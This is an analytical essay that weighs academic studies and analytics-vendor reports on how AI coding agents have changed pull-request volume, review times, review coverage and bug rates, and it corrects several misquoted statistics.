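Change requests depend on the reviewer as well as the draft. The junior engineer in the interview also said that after AI-generated commits caused outages, the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code. A rule like that makes PRs wait longer for fewer reviewers, who are probably more critical, even if the drafts are as good as before.

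This explanation overlaps with the quality explanation, because the company wrote the rule in response to bad code. But if the agents improve and the rule stays, review will remain slow for reasons that have little to do with the agents' current code. It is unclear how common such rules are, since this account comes from one of 21 interviews.

Reviewers may also request more changes because fixes now take less time. Before agents, a reviewer might have let a clumsy function name pass rather than take up an hour of a colleague's time. The request is easier to justify if the colleague's agent can make the change in two minutes. In that case, change requests would rise along with the quality of the merged code, and it would be a mistake to count them as signs of bad drafts.

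Skipped reviews could also distort the averages. Suppose a firm reviews 100 PRs and requests changes on 13. If it then stops reviewing the 40 simplest ones and nothing else changes, it requests changes on 13 of the remaining 60, or 22%, which is most of the way from 13% to 25%. This distortion arises only if the share is calculated among reviewed PRs, and neither Pipeline Mag nor Woodruff reports what happened to human review coverage. Forty percent is a lot of PRs to stop reviewing, but the mandate company's human coverage fell by 21 percentage points, so it is conceivable for a single firm.

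He and colleagues also found that a smaller share of PRs at that company received written human comments. The company's target for merged PRs may have contributed to this looser review, and most of the firms in Jellyfish's data presumably had no such target. Jellyfish's customers also pay to monitor their engineering, so they may take review more seriously than most companies.

Two days earlier, Woodruff had written that most overloaded teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version. Woodruff was persuaded partly because bug reports per developer did not rise significantly after adoption, and if anything fell slightly. Woodruff concludes that reviewers are catching the extra faults and that the bottleneck is "the control doing its job". That may well be true, but another possible explanation is that firms shipped only a little more finished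 work, so users had only a little more in which to find bugs. Woodruff also points out that counting bug reports in Jira is very different from counting production outages, for which the paper has no data.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of individual developers, finds a similar gap between code and finished software. It combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tool. The latest reported figures come from a version with more than 500,000 developers, which Pipeline Mag described in October. In that version, autonomous agents increased commits by an estimated 240%, the number of projects by 80% and releases (packaged versions that users can install) by 30%. The version of May 27, 2026 covers more than 100,000 developers and estimates increases of 180%, 50% and 30%.

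According to the May version, Demirer and colleagues match each developer who adopts a tool with another developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. They look back a year because many of today's apparent non-adopters use AI tools privately. The matched developer must have been about as active on the date of adoption and over the preceding 12 weeks. GitHub could have changed between the two years for other reasons, so the researchers ran the same comparison for coding tools without AI as a placebo test. They also checked that the two groups' activity had followed the same path before adoption.

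Even with the matching, people may adopt a new tool just as they start an ambitious project, which might explain part of the very large increases, well above what Chen and Stratton find. But Demirer and colleagues measure the effect on a person who uses the tool, while Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm that has bought it.

In the May version, developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as they would have without AI. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many PRs, worked in 1.5 times as many repositories, and put out 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues say the increases shrink between writing code and releasing it because of human work at the later stages, including review.

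Their model of production makes this precise. At each stage, output depends on what arrives from the stage before and on human effort, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. An elasticity that far below one means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage in which both inputs matter equally, with X for incoming code and H for human effort, output is

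Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code and human effort both equal 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to only 1.21, and even unlimited code would not raise it above 1.26. The equal weights are illustrative, but with any weights, output has a ceiling that only more human effort, or automating that effort, can raise.

However, these numbers are weaker evidence about code review than this might suggest. The fall from 17.3 to 2.5 happens before there is a pull request to review, and much of it could come from verbose code or larger commits, without any human bottleneck. The fall from 2.5 to 1.3 comes later, but it relies on a count of releases, and a team that releases a new version every month will make twelve releases a year whether each contains ten changes or thirty.

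Some of the gap may also close with time, because code written today may ship weeks or months later and, as Quartz (2026) points out, autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. But Demirer and colleagues' data from four app marketplaces do not suggest that a large increase in useful software was coming. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces.

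### Taking a better model away for 19 days

If poor drafts hold up review, a better model should help. Hua (2026) tested part of this idea in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, using an interruption in access to a stronger model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, but three days later a US export-control directive forced the company to cut off all customers. Access returned on July 1. In the meantime, most users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real programming tasks, compared with Fable 5's 80.0%.

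Hua followed 297 GitHub users who had opened at least one PR with Fable 5 in its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua identified which model had helped with a PR from a line that Claude Code can add to name it. Among the 297, the share of PRs naming Fable 5 went from 82% before the cutoff to under 1% during it and 27% afterward. Developers didn't choose when the cutoff happened, which removes the usual problem that people save the hardest tasks for the best model.

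Hua uses difference-in-differences to compare the share of PRs merged within seven days during the suspension with the average for the two periods when Fable 5 was available. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

The test had little room to show an improvement because these developers were already getting 92.7% of their PRs merged within a week before the release. Even a perfect model could have added only about 7 points. The interval still allows an effect of 4.3 points, which would mean that Fable 5 led to more than half of the PRs that would otherwise have missed the one-week mark being merged in time.

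Other results in the paper make a large benefit less likely. Hua compared the week before and the week after each of five ordinary model upgrades in 2026 and found that the merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. Across six upgrades, developers who switched models merged 2.4% more PRs a week than those who did not, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%. Unlike the merge rate, this measure has no upper limit. The share of PRs that failed an automated test or similar check barely changed. Developers chose when to upgrade, so these comparisons are less clean than the one based on the suspension. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. Their PR descriptions did not get longer or mention more files after the upgrades, which fits this explanation.

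We can't learn much about human reviewers from these results, because most of these PRs didn't have any. In a sample of 2,019, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from another account. The median time to merge was under half an hour. A merge here means that the author was satisfied. Hua acknowledges that if differences between models appear mainly when someone else reviews the work, these estimates are too small.

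The self-merged PRs are also relevant to Demirer and colleagues' results, since both studies use public GitHub activity, although their samples differ. If many of the developers whose gains shrank between PRs and releases also approved their own work, a shortage of reviewers can't explain why their gains shrank. Deciding what to build, testing it and preparing a release also take human work, and a developer working alone has to do all of it.

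A better test of the quality explanation would track change requests at firms that require review, before and after they switch to a stronger model. The two versions of Chen and Stratton's paper offer a rough substitute, because models improved between March and August 2026. If poor drafts were the main problem, the review burden per PR should have started to fall. It was slightly higher in the November version, with comments up 38.6%, compared with 35% in the earlier version, and review time up 56%, compared with 49%. But agents were also writing a larger share of the code by then, and the additional AI-written PRs could have raised the average even if each one had become easier to review.

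## What engineering-analytics companies report from their customers' data

The percentages that articles quote most often about AI and code review come from companies that sell engineering analytics. These include Jellyfish, whose tracking software supplied Chen and Stratton's records, and its competitors Faros, LinearB and DX. CircleCI sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, and its reports on those automated runs show little about how long people take to review.

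These companies have data on more developers than most researchers can get. But their reports are also marketing, and unlike Chen and Stratton's study, none of them tracks adopters alongside firms that have not adopted yet.

### Faros: the same teams at low and high AI adoption

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports the largest numbers. It covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years, with analysis as of March 2026. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI adoption with its two quarters of highest adoption. Median time in review rose 441.5%, to 5.4 times as long. Average time in review rose 199.6%, and the median wait for a first review rose 156.6%.

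A year earlier, Faros used the same method on 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams and found that review time rose 91%. Faros did not say whether the figure was a mean or a median, or whether it included the wait for a reviewer. The samples are different and each percentage is a change from its own baseline, so the two results don't show that delays grew from 91% to 441% in a year.

AI use in most teams rises over time, so the low-adoption quarters are usually the early ones, which makes this a before-and-after comparison. It removes lasting differences between teams, but not the effects of other changes within a team over those two years, such as layoffs, a growing codebase or stricter review rules.

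Neither report adjusts review time for PR size. In the 2025 data, the average PR grew by 154%, more than review time did, so larger PRs alone could explain the increase in review time. That explanation is less plausible for 2026, when PRs grew by 51.3% but average review time tripled.

Faros concludes that reviewers are working harder on code that was not ready for review. Its timing data can't show that, because they measure elapsed time rather than effort. Most of the timing data come from task trackers such as Jira, so "time in review" is apparently how long a task sits in a review column before someone moves it, whether or not anyone is reading the code. Faros says its data on the wait for a first PR review also come from these trackers, but they don't normally record that wait, so its description of the source may be too broad.

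Faros reports that PRs merged without any review rose 31.3%. That is the rate of increase, not the share of PRs that went unreviewed, and Faros doesn't give the starting level. If the figure refers to the share of PRs, that share could have risen from 5% to 6.6% or from 40% to 52.5%. If it refers to the number of PRs, which the wording allows, much of the increase comes from developers merging 16.2% more PRs each, and the unreviewed share would have risen by only about 13% (1.313 divided by 1.162).

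However, Faros counts an AI review as a review. AI agents reviewed a quarter of the PRs in this dataset, up from none in the previous one, so the share that no person reviewed may have risen much more.

### Incidents per PR more than tripled, but incidents did not

According to Faros, incidents per PR rose 242.7%, while monthly incidents rose 57.9%. If both figures counted the same incidents, the number of PRs would have fallen by more than half (1.579 divided by 3.427 is 0.46), but merged PRs per developer went up. If PRs rose 16.2% and incidents rose 57.9%, incidents per PR would rise by about 36%.

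The figures could come from different sets of teams. They could also all be correct for the same teams, if Faros averaged each team's percentage change, which its method note leaves open. Here is an invented example with two teams:

| | Low AI adoption | High AI adoption | Change in incidents per PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1 incident in 100 PRs | 4 incidents in 50 PRs | +700% |
| Team B | 10 incidents in 100 PRs | 12 incidents in 180 PRs | −33% |
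| Both together | 11 incidents in 200 PRs | 16 incidents in 230 PRs | +26% |

The average of the two teams' changes is +333%, although total incidents rose by only 45% and PRs by 15%. Team A dominates the average because it started with a single incident. Incidents are rare in most teams, so per-team ratios like this are very unstable.

The bug counts are much more consistent with each other. Bugs per developer rose 54% and bugs per PR rose 28.7%, which implies about 20% more PRs per developer, close to the 16.2% that Faros reports. The per-PR figure is more useful for judging whether each change became riskier, and the per-developer figure is more useful for staffing a support team. Faros has not yet checked whether larger PRs explain the increases in bugs and incidents, but says it will in a later edition.

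The selection of measures also makes the report look more dramatic. Faros published only measures that had data from at least six companies and a statistically significant correlation with AI use. Measures that stayed the same as AI use grew are therefore missing, and readers can't tell how many there were.

Faros sells a platform for tracking companies' AI spending, choosing between models and enforcing rules on their use. Its report calls the trouble "an authoring problem, not a review problem" and recommends giving coding agents better context and guardrails. The advice may be good, but the review times don't show that authoring is the problem, because overloaded reviewers would cause similar delays even if the code were good.

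### LinearB: which pull requests wait

The claim that agent-written PRs wait 5.3 times longer for review comes from LinearB's *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report '26* (2026), which draws on 8.1 million PRs from 4,800 teams in 42 countries. LinearB doesn't state the period covered, but its monthly chart of merge rates runs from January to September 2025, so the agents are mostly those in use that year. The 5.3 figure compares kinds of PR, not time periods.

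| Kind of PR | Lines changed | Pickup time | Review time after pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened by an agent | 293 | 1,055 minutes | 382 minutes |
| Written with an assistant | 408 | 496 minutes | 194 minutes |
| Written without AI | 157 | 201 minutes | 252 minutes |

These figures are all 75th percentiles, the level that a quarter of PRs exceed. The well-known ratio is 1,055 to 201, or about 5.2, and it applies only to the wait before someone starts reviewing. After pickup, agents' PRs took about 1.5 times as long to be merged as unassisted ones. Percentiles can't strictly be added, but combining the two phases suggests that agents' PRs took closer to three times as long overall than five times.

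LinearB does not adjust for PR size, but size probably doesn't explain most of the wait. PRs written with an assistant were larger than the agents' PRs, and reviewers still got to them in less than half the time. General overload can't explain it either, because unassisted PRs presumably wait for many of the same reviewers. LinearB suggests that agents often work on low-priority tasks and that their PRs have no human owner to ask for a review, either of which would delay even a PR with excellent code.

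The same lack of an owner may explain why only 32.7% of agents' PRs were merged within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. But 60% of organizations merged at least 42% of their agent PRs in that time, so a few organizations with many abandoned agent PRs probably pull the overall figure down.

LinearB's *The AI engineering productivity gap* uses later data, covering 2.7 million PRs at 253 organizations from February to May 2026. The top tenth of organizations merged at least 79% of their agents' PRs within 30 days, while the bottom 40% merged less than 37%. Even at the organizations that used autonomous agents most, those agents opened fewer than 5% of PRs, so the 5.3 figure applies to a small part of what these customers' reviewers see.

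In *Engineering benchmarks and research*, LinearB asks anyone citing the figures to name the percentile, keep the three kinds of PR separate and treat every AI finding as a correlation. A post on the company's own blog, *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* (Pearson, 2026), doesn't follow the first two rules. Pearson writes that AI-generated PRs wait more than 16 hours "on average", but that their reviews go faster once they begin, at 194 minutes. The wait is for agents' PRs, which had the slowest reviews of the three kinds, while the 194 minutes is for PRs written with an assistant.

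Pearson infers that reviewers only skim AI-written code because the interval is just 194 minutes. Some of the managers LinearB surveyed complained of rubber-stamping. But the interval covers all the time that passes up to the merge, so it can also be short because the author answered quickly. In *Code generation is faster than ever, but shipping value isn't*, Pearson offers LinearB's AI code reviews and workflow automation as a remedy for the delays.

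### Jellyfish and DX: more merging, and one faster clock

By contrast, Jellyfish's own headline figure is a 24% drop in the time from a PR's first commit to its merge as a company goes from no AI use to full use. Arcolano (2025) reports this in *What Data from 20 Million Pull Requests Reveal About AI Transformation*, along with a doubling of merged PRs per engineer. Arcolano, then Jellyfish's head of research, analyzed data from about 1,000 customers with 200,000 developers from June 2024 until late 2025. Each data point covers one company in one week. For time to merge, each point is the company's median for that week, and the 24% is the average trend across all the points.

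Chen and Stratton found much longer reviews in data from the same company, but both results can be right because the 24% drop covers coding as well as review. Suppose a PR takes 20 hours from first commit to submission and 10 more to merge. If review takes 49% longer and coding drops to about 8 hours, the total still falls by 24%. Some of the apparent saving on coding may also be a measurement artifact. If a developer has an AI tool write the whole change before the first commit, the time spent writing it isn't counted.

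The AI use also differs. Arcolano looked mainly at interactive tools, and autonomous agents accounted for less than 0.2% of merged PRs in the last three months of the data. That share would not include agent use that left no trace in the PR.

The 24% has much the same timing problem as Faros's results. The median company's AI use rose from 22% to nearly 90% over the period, so weeks of low use come mostly from 2024. Companies with high use may also differ from the rest in ways that make them faster, such as how they organize their code. Companies that keep their code in a few repositories merged about four times as many PRs at full adoption as at none, while those with the most scattered code showed almost no gain. Arcolano suggests that AI tools lack context when a task spans several repositories.

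PRs were 18% larger at full adoption, and Arcolano doesn't adjust merge times for this. Jellyfish found no significant relationship between AI use and either reverts or new bug tickets. This conflicts with the increase in bugs per PR that Faros reports. However, Jellyfish's data end earlier, and a relationship may still exist even if it is not significant among one company's customers.

DX sells a platform that measures developer productivity through surveys and system data. DX's *AI-assisted engineering*, from the fourth quarter of 2025, compares how many PRs developers merge by how often they use AI, but it doesn't report review times. Among 51,000 developers, the median daily user merged 2.3 PRs a week, about 60% more than the median non-user's 1.4. This compares different people at one time, so the gap includes any advantage that heavy users already had. Early adopters had such an advantage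 at the company He and colleagues studied. DX also warns that few non-users remain to compare with.

LinearB partly avoids this problem by comparing developers with themselves a year earlier. By its count, the typical developer who used AI on at least three-quarters of coding days merged 95.7% more PRs than a year before. The group's total output rose more, by 134%, because a minority made very large gains. LinearB's chief technology officer nevertheless said on a podcast that cycles had not become much shorter, according to Zigler's *Elite AI-driven engineering teams double PR output while others stall*. The extra PRs came from developers running more work in parallel.

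### How the review figures can be so far apart

| Source | What the comparison is | What the clock covers | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faros, 2025 | Same teams, low and high AI adoption | "Review time", not defined further | Not specified | +91% |
| Faros, 2026 | Same teams, low and high AI adoption | Wait for first review | Median | +156.6% |
| Faros, 2026 | Same teams, low and high AI adoption | Time in review | Mean | +199.6% |
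| Faros, 2026 | Same teams, low and high AI adoption | Time in review | Median | +441.5% |
| LinearB | Agents' PRs and unassisted PRs | Pickup only | 75th percentile | 5.2 times |
| LinearB | Agents' PRs and unassisted PRs | Pickup to merge | 75th percentile | 1.5 times |
| Arcolano | Company-weeks from no AI use to full use | First commit to merge | Trend in weekly medians | −24% |

Faros's 5.4-fold increase and LinearB's ratio of 5.2 are similar by coincidence and don't confirm each other. Faros measured how much longer work of all kinds spends in review than it used to, while LinearB compared how long agents' PRs and unassisted PRs wait for review.

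The percentages also depend on how busy reviewers were beforehand, so two companies could accurately report very different increases for the same tool. If arrivals rise by 16.2%, the increase in merged PRs per developer that Faros reports, the queue formula W = 1/(m − a) shows the effect. A reviewer who can handle 10 PRs a day (m) and used to receive 8 (a) would see the average time grow by about 180%, close to Faros's average. A reviewer who started at half of capacity would see an increase of only about 19%.

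The choice of statistic matters almost as much. A few PRs wait for days, so a "typical wait" is hard to interpret unless the statistic is named. LinearB's report gives the same benchmarks in four versions, one in the main text and three in an appendix. At the boundary of the lowest tier, the bottom 40% of organizations, pickup takes about 1 hour at the median, 16 hours at the 75th percentile and 63 hours at the 90th. The slowest PRs raise the average to 22 hours, above the 75th percentile.

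A few very slow PRs can't explain Faros's largest number, though, since they would hardly move a median. If the median review time used to be 2 hours and the average 20, for example, Faros's percentages would bring them to 10.8 and 60 hours. The median would grow by a larger percentage because it started so low, while the average would grow by many more hours. If Faros's figure is a median, as it appears to be, the delay reached ordinary PRs as well as the slowest ones.

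Chen and Stratton's estimate that AI adoption increased review latency by about half is better than any of these, because their study had a comparison group. Faros's figures make it plausible that some teams had much longer delays, but they don't show how much of the delay AI caused.

### The misquoted "19% slower"

In *The Review Bottleneck*, a post for a company that sells a dashboard for pull requests (PRs), Nijat writes that LinearB's analysis of 8.1 million PRs found that developers "feel 20% faster but are actually 19% slower". Nijat repeats this claim in *Code Review Is the New Bottleneck*, as do other articles.

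LinearB's report does not report a 19% slowdown or estimate how much faster developers feel. Its closest figures are the 19.1% of survey respondents who were "somewhat unconfident" in the quality of AI-generated code, and one manager's expectation that AI would speed up delivery by 20%. In the same survey, 76% reported at least some improvement in coding speed or output.

The numbers match those from a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* correctly credits METR. The articles therefore misattribute the result, making a finding from 16 people appear to be based on 8.1 million PRs.

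The misattribution probably began when someone treated neighboring statistics as if they came from the same source. Nijat's first post opens with Faros's 2025 figures, without naming Faros, and then moves directly to LinearB. In *The PR Review Bottleneck*, Nijat credits LinearB with Faros's 91% figure as well.

Other writers name the right company but misstate what it measured. Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* that the defect rate per developer went "from 9% to 54%", but those figures are the increases in bugs per developer from Faros's two reports, not defect rates.

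*The Review Gap Is Now Measurable* (2026), from Hyrax, which sells automated review, applies the long wait found for agents' PRs to PRs written with an assistant. It also describes the 861% rise in code churn reported by Faros as a rise in lines that developers rewrote within two weeks. Faros defines churn as the ratio of deleted to added lines in a quarter, and cautions that the deleted lines may be old code that teams finally had time to replace.

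## Review of AI-written changes in open-source projects

Open-source projects keep their pull requests and review discussions public, so studies of them are easier to check than reports from analytics companies. But nobody logs which tools contributors use, and many projects have only one active developer, who has no colleague to ask for a review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing whether organizations that develop AI understand their own code. As evidence, it counts reviews in 2,135 public repositories of 224 such organizations, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Merged pull requests (PRs) rose from 54,000 to 162,000 a quarter between the two periods. The paper counts a merged PR as reviewed if someone other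 than its author submitted a formal review, even an approval without comment, within eight weeks of the PR's creation.

The researchers group the 42 accounts that merged 300 or more PRs in any one quarter separately, as "fleet operators". They label any other PR as AI-authored if an AI tool left a note in its commits, if an agent's account opened it, or if its branch has an agent-style name, such as one beginning with "codex/".

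| Kind of merged PR | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | June 2026 | June 2026, weighted by contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77% | 79% | 78% |
| AI detected | None found | 71% | 78% |
| Fleet accounts | 49% | 20% | 44% |

People reviewed close to 80% of PRs with no detected AI throughout. Bodkin and colleagues don't report a combined figure, but adding up their monthly counts shows that review coverage of merged PRs fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without the fleet accounts, it barely changed, going from 77.4% to 77.0%. Almost all of the fall therefore comes from these few dozen accounts, whose share of merged PRs grew from 5% to 15%.

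The fleet figure depends heavily on which repositories are in the sample. Among the 332 repositories active in every quarter, people reviewed 44% of fleet PRs in June 2026, not far below the 49% of early 2024. Subtracting these repositories from the total gives a rate of about 13% for all the others. Nobody classified what the fleet PRs contained. Some of the accounts may belong to engineers who run many agents at once, and others may only run scripts that make version-number updates few people would want to read.

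Merged PRs without a human review rose from about 4,000 a month to about 16,000, even though review coverage was stable. A little over half of the increase came from ordinary accounts. Part of the increase reflects new projects joining the sample.

### Why the gap depends on the weighting

In a typical month, coverage of AI-authored PRs was 8.1 percentage points lower than coverage of PRs with no AI detected. The gap ranged from 1 point in December 2025 to 18 in February 2026. The gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository by its number of core contributors instead of its number of PRs.

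An invented example shows how this can happen. A project with 20 core contributors reviews 80% of the PRs it merges, and in one month it merges 900 ordinary PRs and 100 AI-authored ones. A project with two contributors reviews 40% and merges 100 of each. Both projects review AI-authored and ordinary PRs at the same rate. Pooling the PRs, however, gives review rates of 76% for ordinary PRs (760 of 1,000) and 60% for AI-authored ones (120 of 200). The 16-point gap arises because the smaller project, which reviews less, supplies half of the AI-authored PRs but only a tenth of the ordinary ones. If each project's review rates are instead weighted by its number of contributors, both averages are 76%.

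The pooled figure is the right one for estimating how much AI-written code nobody else has reviewed. The weighted figure is better for judging whether reviewers let AI-authored changes through more easily, and it shows little sign that they do. However, the two weighted averages for June don't cover the same set of repositories, since 730 contribute to the average for PRs without detected AI and 459 to the average for AI-authored PRs. The 95% interval for the AI-authored average runs from 73% to 82%, so the two groups could still differ by a few points.

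### AI use that leaves no trace

By the second quarter of 2026, Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in 17% of submitted PRs, which they call a minimum. OpenAI's command-line version of Codex leaves no marker by default, and many projects combine a PR's commits into one when they merge it, which can erase the markers other tools leave.

The output of regular contributors suggests that actual AI use is well above the detected level. Contributors with detected AI use submitted a median of 3.0 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024, while those without any submitted 2.3 times as much. The second group's projects may have been growing for other reasons, but such a large increase in two years would be surprising if most of these contributors were still writing all their code by hand.

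Suppose 40% of the PRs in the "no AI" group are AI-written, and that people review these as often as the detected ones, at 71%. For the group to average 79%, people would have to review about 84% of the PRs written without AI, so the true pooled gap would be 13 points instead of 8. The measured gap could also be too large. A developer who edits an assistant's suggestions and submits them under their own name may get more review than an agent that opens its own PR, and the hidden AI-written PRs could then raise the group's average.

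The early-2024 baseline has a milder form of the same problem, because programmers were already using chatbots and autocomplete and the detection method can't identify either.

### Fewer comments per line, mostly because changes got longer

Bodkin and colleagues also measure review depth by counting human comments per thousand changed lines in PRs that a person reviewed. The rate fell from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 in June 2026 for PRs with no detected AI, and to 1.44 for AI-authored ones, or 46% and 36% of the starting level. The researchers think the decline suggests reduced attention.

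The last two rows of this table are calculated from the paper's monthly totals. They split the decline into two parts, which the paper doesn't do.

| | Early 2024, no AI detected | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed PR | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed PR | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

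Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each PR, and longer PRs account for the rest of the fall in comments per line. In June 2026, AI-authored PRs received as many comments per PR as the others, and fewer per line only because they were 28% longer.

It is hard to tell how much less closely people read, because the line counts include generated files and code copied from elsewhere, up to 20,000 lines per PR. A few such PRs can raise the average considerably, and reviewers are right to skip most of that code. But if the extra lines are ordinary code, a reviewer who leaves fewer comments on a change two-thirds longer has probably examined each line less closely. As at the company with the PR target, total comments increased, but more slowly than the code. Comments on non-fleet PRs roughly doubled, from about 18,000 to about 37,000 a month, while the lines in reviewed PRs increased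 almost fivefold.

### Reviews also got lighter where no agents were visible

Comments became sparser on both kinds of PR, so AI may not have been the cause. Awan (2026) addresses this question in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, which follows 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they began working with agents and compares them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity.

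After projects adopted agents, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Awan found the same changes in the control repositories and concludes that they reflect a wider trend rather than the agents. The only large effect that remained after accounting for this trend was on PR descriptions, which became 77% longer. Testing improved slightly, and the amount of coding stayed stable.

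This is a serious problem for any claim about review that rests only on comparing earlier and later months, including the fall in comments that Bodkin and colleagues report and much of the vendor evidence. PR counts in *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) show a similar problem. After open-source repositories adopted AI tools, the average number of PRs opened rose from 5.1 to 6.3, a statistically significant increase. But when the researchers fitted each outcome's trend before adoption and checked whether its level or slope changed at adoption, they found no reliable change in PRs opened or merged.

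Awan's result does not rule out AI as a cause, though, because the controls may have been using it too. The study uses AIDev, a public dataset of agents' PRs. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies agents by their bot accounts, by labels that their platforms add and by information in commits. A repository can therefore appear free of agents even if its developers use autocomplete, a chatbot or an agent on their own computers.

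Suppose full AI use makes reviews 20% shorter. If use rises from 20% to 90% among the adopters, their reviews shorten by 14%. If it also rises from 10% to 60% among the controls, theirs shorten by 10%. Difference-in-differences would then attribute only 4 percentage points to AI, which might well be undetectable with 228 controls. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), another study of coding agents, deals with part of this problem by separating repositories already exposed to AI tools from those that were not. For review, the safest reading of Awan is that starting to use a visible agent made little difference beyond the changes already happening everywhere.

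In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) also use AIDev but, more worryingly, they think the reviewers were becoming habituated and approving by reflex. They followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent PRs during seven months of 2025, and split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of reviews, inline comments fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

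Human-written PRs in the same repositories serve as a comparison group. Approvals of these PRs fell from 38% of reviews in January to 29% in June, while approvals of agents' PRs rose from 31% in January to 42% in July. A general relaxation of standards should have raised both rates.

However, these are shares of review records, not of PRs. A PR approved after two rounds of comments has an approval share of one in three, and one approved after a single round has a share of one in two. The share would rise if agents wrote better code, even if reviewers remained as careful, and the researchers have no measure of code quality over time. Approvals of human-written PRs could also have fallen because people had begun giving the simple tasks to agents. The decline in comments is better evidence of habituation, but Yu and colleagues don't compare it with the trend for human-written PRs. Awan's controls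 suggest that reviews were becoming less detailed anyway.

The two studies also disagree about speed. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from a PR's opening to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This measure includes reviews in later rounds, so it also counts time that agents or their users spent on revisions. The increase could also mean that a backlog was building up.

### More reviewing for the most experienced contributors

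*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids the problem of undisclosed AI use among controls, because it covers a time when hardly anyone had such tools. In June 2021, GitHub released a limited preview of Copilot that supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. Employees of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, were among the few with access. The study compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned public repositories written mainly in those languages with 1,095 written in others, such as Java and C#, over the year before the preview and the year after it.

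In the supported languages, added lines of code rose by 17.7% and PRs by 4.3%, relative to the other languages. PR authors also added 2.4% more commits after submitting their PRs, with the number of PRs held constant. Xu and colleagues interpret this rework as a sign that the first drafts were worse.

The effects differed greatly with how active contributors had been before the preview. The quarter who had made the most commits, whom Xu and colleagues call the core, reviewed 6.5% more PRs afterward and made 19% fewer commits of their own. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more PRs. The researchers conclude that Copilot helped newcomers produce more code, and that experts did less of their own programming in order to check it.

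Extra reviewing could plausibly reduce the number of commits core contributors make, but the sizes of the two changes are hard to reconcile. By the paper's estimate, each core contributor did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. For the reviews to have displaced the commits, each review would have to take as long as about 16 commits. Unless these reviews were extraordinarily demanding, something else must explain most of the drop.

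Regression to the mean is one possible explanation. People who rank in the top quarter for one year have often had an unusually busy year, and many will do less in the next, while the least active can hardly do less than before. Comparing both groups with equally active people in the other languages would remove this effect. But the paper's equations include no separate time trend for core contributors in the comparison group, so part of both changes in commits may have nothing to do with Copilot. The increase in reviewing is less exposed to this problem, because Xu and colleagues ranked people by commits rather than reviews. The statistical evidence for it is weaker, though, as the core's increase relative to other contributors is significant only at the 10% level.

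Xu and colleagues couldn't see who used Copilot, and the 2021 version only completed code as people typed. Today's agents produce far more code to review. If core contributors still do most of the reviewing, the shift could be much larger now, but their data can't show that.

### Where the 61% comes from

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. It found that 61.4% had no recorded review by a person or an AI tool, and another 22.7% had comments only from AI reviewers. People visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%, so 84% had no recorded human review. People sometimes cite the 61% as the share without human review, but that leaves out the pull requests that only AI tools reviewed. Either figure seems irreconcilable with review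 coverage of 70% or more, which would leave at most 30% unreviewed.

| Source | PRs counted | What counts as human review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged, AI detected, June 2026 | Formal review, with or without a comment | 71% |
| Duma and colleagues | Agents' PRs in repositories that also have human-written PRs in the data | Written comment | 30% |
| Duma and colleagues | All agents' PRs in the sample | Written comment | 16% |

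Most of the difference comes from how the two studies define a review. Duma and colleagues count every PR without comments as unreviewed because they could not identify silent approvals. Bodkin and colleagues count silent approvals as reviews, and in their data people left inline comments on only 20–26% of merged PRs outside the fleet accounts. If only PRs with such comments counted as reviewed, the two studies' results would be fairly close.

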